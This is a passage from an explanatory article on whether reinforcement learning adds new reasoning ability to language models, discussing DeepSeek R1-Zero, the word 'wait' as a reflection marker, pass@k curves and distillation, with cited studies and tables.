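In 18 usable cases of zero RL, in which reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, the base model did not use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these cases, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of them. By contrast, of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces (long worked solutions, usually written by another reasoning model) from a base without "wait", 13 began using it. The other tended to open its sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

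The table lists some of the cases. OLMo-3 is especially informative because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. "Mid-training" is a late phase of pre-training that uses more carefully selected text.

| Model and training | Accuracy, before → after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
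| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

(Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain is partly an artefact, because its base model scores badly with the template used for the test.)

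OLMo-3 barely used "wait" after ordinary pre-training. It used the word more often after mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the training text, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the word's frequency. Someone who looked only at the reinforcement learning stage would have seen a rise much like the one DeepSeek reported, and might have credited it to reinforcement learning alone.

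General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception among the 18. Its base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning the model used the word regularly, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that this behavior was latent in the base because Qwen3's developers had put more reasoning and synthetic text into a late stage of pre-training. They don't know whether that text included reasoning traces. When they trained the same base with their own recipe, the frequency of "wait" was still below the threshold at the end of the run, so the behavior also depends on the details of training.

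The recipe can even remove the word "wait". The team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", which brought the word's frequency to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the model never wrote "wait" in about three million tokens. A second run with a much higher length limit had nearly the same result, so shorter answers alone do not explain the word's disappearance. Reinforcement learning keeps what helps earn reward in a given set-up, and "wait" apparently did not help in this one.

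One of the team's tests bears on Kambhampati's suspicion that "wait" need not correspond to any checking. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the solutions with errors and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the gap widened from 27 to 48 percentage points. In this model, at least, "wait" is evidence of an error, and reinforcement learning made it stronger evidence.

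These results apply to R1-Zero only by analogy. The models studied have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion, and the team did not measure DeepSeek-V3-Base. The team also traced the word "wait", but a model can reflect without writing it. Liu's team found that Qwen2.5 base models, which almost never write "wait", do write "double-check" and "re-examine". Still, DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes wrote "wait" and R1-Zero wrote it often, which fits the pattern in OLMo-3, where training made a word the model already used more common.

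### Zero RL at a trillion parameters

Tang, Cao and colleagues, from Renmin University of China, Ant Group and other institutions, argue in *Ring-Zero* (July 2026) that reflection does truly emerge in larger models. They report that a trillion-parameter base model trained with zero RL learned more from each example and reached a higher level than a 104-billion-parameter model. They also report that it spontaneously developed several strategies, including self-verification, parallel reasoning and clearly structured formatting, without human-written reasoning to copy. In their view, such results make hand-designed reasoning techniques redundant.

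The researchers intervened in the training more than this suggests. In the first stage, they chose an update that amplifies improbable reasoning tokens, added up the contributions of all tokens so that longer correct answers would have more influence, and gradually raised the length limit. They did this explicitly to encourage longer answers, so the lengthening is not evidence that answers grew spontaneously. The answers then became so long and repetitive that training was unstable. The team took the shortest correct answer to each question, had the model identify and remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results before more reinforcement learning. This selection and editing therefore contributed to the model's concise style.

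Liu's team and Tang's team, in *Ring-Zero*, seem to disagree about the effect of dividing by length. Liu's team removed the division to stop answers from growing, while Tang's team left it out at first to make answers grow and added it later to restrain them. Both can be right, because without the division a long answer has more total influence on the model, whether positive or negative. This encourages length if long answers are mostly correct and discourages it if they are mostly wrong. A trillion-parameter model may well succeed with long answers more often than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which could explain the difference, though neither team tested this.

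The main gap in the evidence on where reflection came from, which Kou's team identified, is that Tang and colleagues do not report how often their base model wrote reflection markers before they trained it. They describe the first stage of training as eliciting "latent capabilities" whose tokens have very low probability in the base model. This is consistent with rare habits becoming common, as in OLMo-3. Their result weakens any claim that self-verification needs human examples during the later stages of training, but it cannot rule out that the model learned it in pre-training.

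### What DeepSeek's base model had read

If R1-Zero inherited its reflection, it must have done so from the text used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek says this text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It included a lot of mathematics and code, and exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to the revised report, this enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones. DeepSeek's critics say something similar. Elsewhere in the same appendix, DeepSeek argues that human solutions often omit reflection and verification. DeepSeek's two statements are consistent, since even a small share of 14.8 trillion tokens could contain many examples of people catching their own mistakes.

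Some of the text came from other models. In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised report, alongside the denial described earlier, that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such text during the "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training, and that everything in that phase came from crawling the web.

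DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, and even after the release OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users. If the cutoff is right, any AI-generated answers the base model learned from on the web came from earlier models such as GPT-4o, which seldom backtrack or correct themselves. Those answers could have taught it to solve problems step by step, but they are unlikely to be the main source of its self-reflection. Outsiders cannot confirm the cutoff or rule out deliberate copying without the training data.

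The "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" mentioned earlier cannot explain R1-Zero's reflection either, because they belong to R1's cold-start examples, which R1-Zero never trained on. For those examples, DeepSeek favoured reasoning that included reflection and verification.

To test whether exposure to reasoning models was necessary, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first, to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, the month before o1. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek concluded that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies on its own through large-scale reinforcement learning.

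The experiment is good evidence that zero RL can improve a model that has never seen the output of o1 or its successors. It is weaker evidence about where reflection comes from, because the model's early release date rules out training on text by reasoning models, but not on human solutions that include checks and corrections. DeepSeek also reported only the model's scores, not how often it used reflective words before or after training. A higher score doesn't imply that a model has learned to reflect, since the Qwen2.5-Math models that Kou's team trained made much larger gains on easier problems without ever starting to use "wait".

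## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability, and what distillation shows

R1-Zero became far better at the AIME during training, but that improvement doesn't show whether it can solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. A model that goes from solving a problem once in ten attempts to nine times in ten has become more reliable, but it may not be able to solve any new problems. Researchers try to separate the two kinds of improvement by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem.

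### What pass@k measures

The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, or **pass@k**, depends on the model's chance p_j of solving each problem j in one attempt. For N problems,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_j)^k\big]$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, A and B, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each. The table compares this model with two possible results of reinforcement learning.

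| | Chance at A | Chance at B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| RL improves both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| RL improves A and loses B | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

If training improves the model on both problems, its score at one attempt rises fivefold, but its score at 64 attempts barely changes because the base model was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 64. If training perfects A at the expense of B, the model scores much higher at one attempt and much lower at 64.

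In practice researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how many of the possible sets of k answers would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

One correct answer in 256 gives a pass@16 of 16/256, or 6.25%.

### The crossing curves

The most influential test came from Tsinghua University in April 2025. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by zero RL. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and visual mathematics, using starting models that had already learned to follow instructions.

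With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, by nearly 30 percentage points at most on the AIME. But the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. Yue and colleagues won a best-paper runner-up award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

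They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on. With further training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell:

| GRPO training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. As further evidence, they measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers to two AIME problems, and it predicted them about as well as its own more typical answers. This evidence is weaker than the curves because it covers only two problems and the measure averages over every token. A long answer can therefore look predictable even if it depends on a few words that the base model would rarely produce.

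### Why the range can shrink

Zhou (July 2026) proposed in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses occur mainly on problems that the base model solves only about 0.2% to 10% of the time. GRPO learns nothing directly from a group of answers that are all wrong. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from 92% of groups of eight and from 85% of groups of 16, the size used for R1-Zero. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters and make the model's output less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training rewards it.

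Zhou's remedy was to first sample eight answers to each problem from the base model. If all eight were wrong, training on that problem only penalized drift from the base model and did not reward answers. Zhou reports that this raised pass@256 to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%, and also raised pass@1.

The explanation is more convincing than the experiment. Zhou's first ordinary GRPO run has identical pass@1 and pass@256 scores to Yue's run at 150 steps on two tests, even though Zhou describes training for 1,000 steps with twice as many questions per step. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but 201 among all problems, which should include that group. The results therefore can't independently confirm the Tsinghua findings.

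### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would give the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Language models do not guess at random, but a base model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by zero RL. A small model distilled from a later release of R1 judged each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the Tsinghua results. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024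 attempts. The difference was less clear on easier tests, where the base model needed few attempts to find a sound solution, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

They also gave a mathematical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let q be the share of a model's attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

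$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound attempts receive an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though nothing checks the reasoning itself, which partly answers Kambhampati's complaint that a model learns nothing about the process from outcomes. This holds only if α is larger than β. Where a model has a reliable shortcut to the answer, the difference between α and β may be too small to matter.

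Such shortcuts do occur. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a small model's chains of thought short and measured how much its answers changed. After reinforcement learning, the written reasoning mattered less to the answer in 19 of 40 puzzle-like tasks. It reliably mattered more only where accuracy had risen by over 50 points. The model could learn to answer many of the tasks without writing any reasoning, which is less likely for the AIME.

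Yue's team had anticipated the objection about guessing. They removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working, and found a similar trend in the remaining 18. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six AIME problems, and the trained model to four of six, so some of the base model's late successes were not lucky guesses. These checks cover only a 7-billion-parameter model and a handful of problems, while Wen's team covered many more attempts by a larger model but relied on a fallible judge. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the crossing on the AIME, but they can hardly explain the crossing in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

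### Longer training and combined skills

The experiments behind the crossing curves were also short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training can extend a model's range. In Wen and colleagues' summary of the argument, earlier runs may have covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began. Liu's team found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

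Other evidence on longer training is mixed. In Yue's 450-step run, more training lowered pass@256. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% in a run that seemed to have levelled off. That is a real gain, but accuracy at one attempt does not measure the range of problems a model can solve. The same paper examines 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

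Reinforcement learning could also extend the range of problems a model can solve without teaching it any new step. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes all five about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, it completes all five about 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four algebraic systems disguised as unfamiliar puzzles. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96, and some problems went from practically unsolvable to solvable.

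Whether this counts as new ability depends on how many attempts a model gets before a problem is judged beyond it. Wang and colleagues allow 128. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem would usually fail all 128 attempts, but it would have about a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000. For longer solutions, the distinction between new and existing ability hardly matters. If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts, which is more than any sampling budget will allow. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in more than a third of attempts. A model trained to write thousands of tokens of reasoning could gain a great deal by making each step more reliable, and for practical purposes the gain would be new.

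The disagreement may also come from the choice of problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. Pre-training covered problems of two to ten operations, and reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on these. When they applied reinforcement learning to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42% on these and still longer problems. They scored the reasoning as well as the answer, so lucky guesses can't account for the improvement. Standard mathematics tests resemble material that large models have already seen in large amounts, which may be why the Tsinghua team found no added ability there.

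### Borrowing a few words from the trained model

Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds, but it doesn't identify what training changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) looked for that change in the model's answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems of 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce that gain by intervening while the base model wrote its answers.

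The main tool was a hybrid of the two models. At each position, both models rank the possible next tokens. If they agree on the first choice, the base model samples a token as usual. If they disagree, the hybrid takes the trained model's first choice, and the base model continues from there. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's token only at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

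| How the answer was written | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, taking its own first choice at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Hybrid | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5 |

"Alright" is the trained model's habitual first word, and it alone recovered 35% of the gain. It presumably steers the base model towards text that works through a problem carefully. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, more than "Alright" did. In a set of successful answers, about three quarters of these later tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Forcing "Wait" by rule more than halved the score, so the word seems to help only in the right place.

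Reinforcement learning thus did more than make the base model favour its own most likely answers. Zhang's team tested whether favouring those answers was enough by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities, and found no consistent gain on the AIME. But the 4% figure can mislead, because the few borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the answers, and finding them required running the trained model at every step.

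With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%, so the curves met again. The hybrid solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not quite over the base model. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The hybrid kept most of the trained model's accuracy and more of the base model's variety, which suggests that reinforcement learning can improve accuracy without a loss of range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove that the training created solutions the base model could never have written.

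### Does this apply to R1-Zero?

Results from a 4-billion-parameter model may not apply well to one with 671 billion. Zhang's training added 9 points on the AIME, while R1-Zero's added 62. Zhang's models also had to finish within 8,192 tokens, and the trained one averaged about 6,500, while R1-Zero could eventually use 65,536. If improved steps help most in long solutions, a tight limit would hide much of the benefit. Qwen3's developers also probably put more worked reasoning into pre-training than DeepSeek did, which would make it easier for a single word to elicit that reasoning.

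There is little evidence on how the effect changes with model size. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on science questions, the trained model's lead over its base narrowed with more attempts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but stayed wide for models of 7 to 9 billion. But the comparison stopped at 16 attempts, and a lead can disappear later. Zhang's 4-billion-parameter model still led its base by more than 8 points at 64 attempts and had lost the lead by 256.

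None of these studies ran the direct test, which would give DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero hundreds of attempts at the same problems. Making 256 attempts at each of the thirty AIME problems would take only 7,680 answers per model, fewer than R1-Zero wrote in 16 steps of its training.

### Distillation

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without using reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to the same base model for more than 10,000 steps, and that version scored 47.0%.

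DeepSeek's direct run does not seem to have been unusually weak. Wen's team reached about 44% when it trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a public recipe for zero RL, while DAPO's creators had reported just over 50%. Imitation gives a small model much more to learn from than reinforcement learning does. The model gets a target for every token and sees approaches it would rarely have tried, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score per answer and can only reinforce what it already produces.

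Yue and colleagues found the same contrast in pass@k. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. They concluded that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from a teacher model.

Size matters because a small base model succeeds less often, which leaves fewer successes to reinforce. This may be why DeepSeek's early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models failed. But size is partly a proxy for what the model learned in pre-training. DeepSeek later made progress with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialized in mathematics, and Zhang's team made progress with only 4 billion parameters.

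These results count against pure reinforcement learning as a recipe for small models, but not against its importance. The small models needed good long solutions to imitate, and DeepSeek produced these largely by reinforcement learning on a very large model, which had itself started from edited R1-Zero solutions. The comparison also doesn't support fine-tuning on human solutions, since the examples were mostly machine-written. The distilled model still scored below R1, at 72.6% against 79.8%.

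Distillation can't show whether the reasoning was new to DeepSeek-V3-Base. A 32-billion-parameter model may learn reasoning from R1 that it would never have found alone, even if the much larger base model could already produce that reasoning once in a thousand attempts. One could test this by fine-tuning the small model on correct solutions sampled from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. If it did nearly as well as the model that learned from R1, most of the improvement would be due to the large model's pre-training. If it did much worse, reinforcement learning must have added something to the solutions that selecting the base model's best attempts could not.
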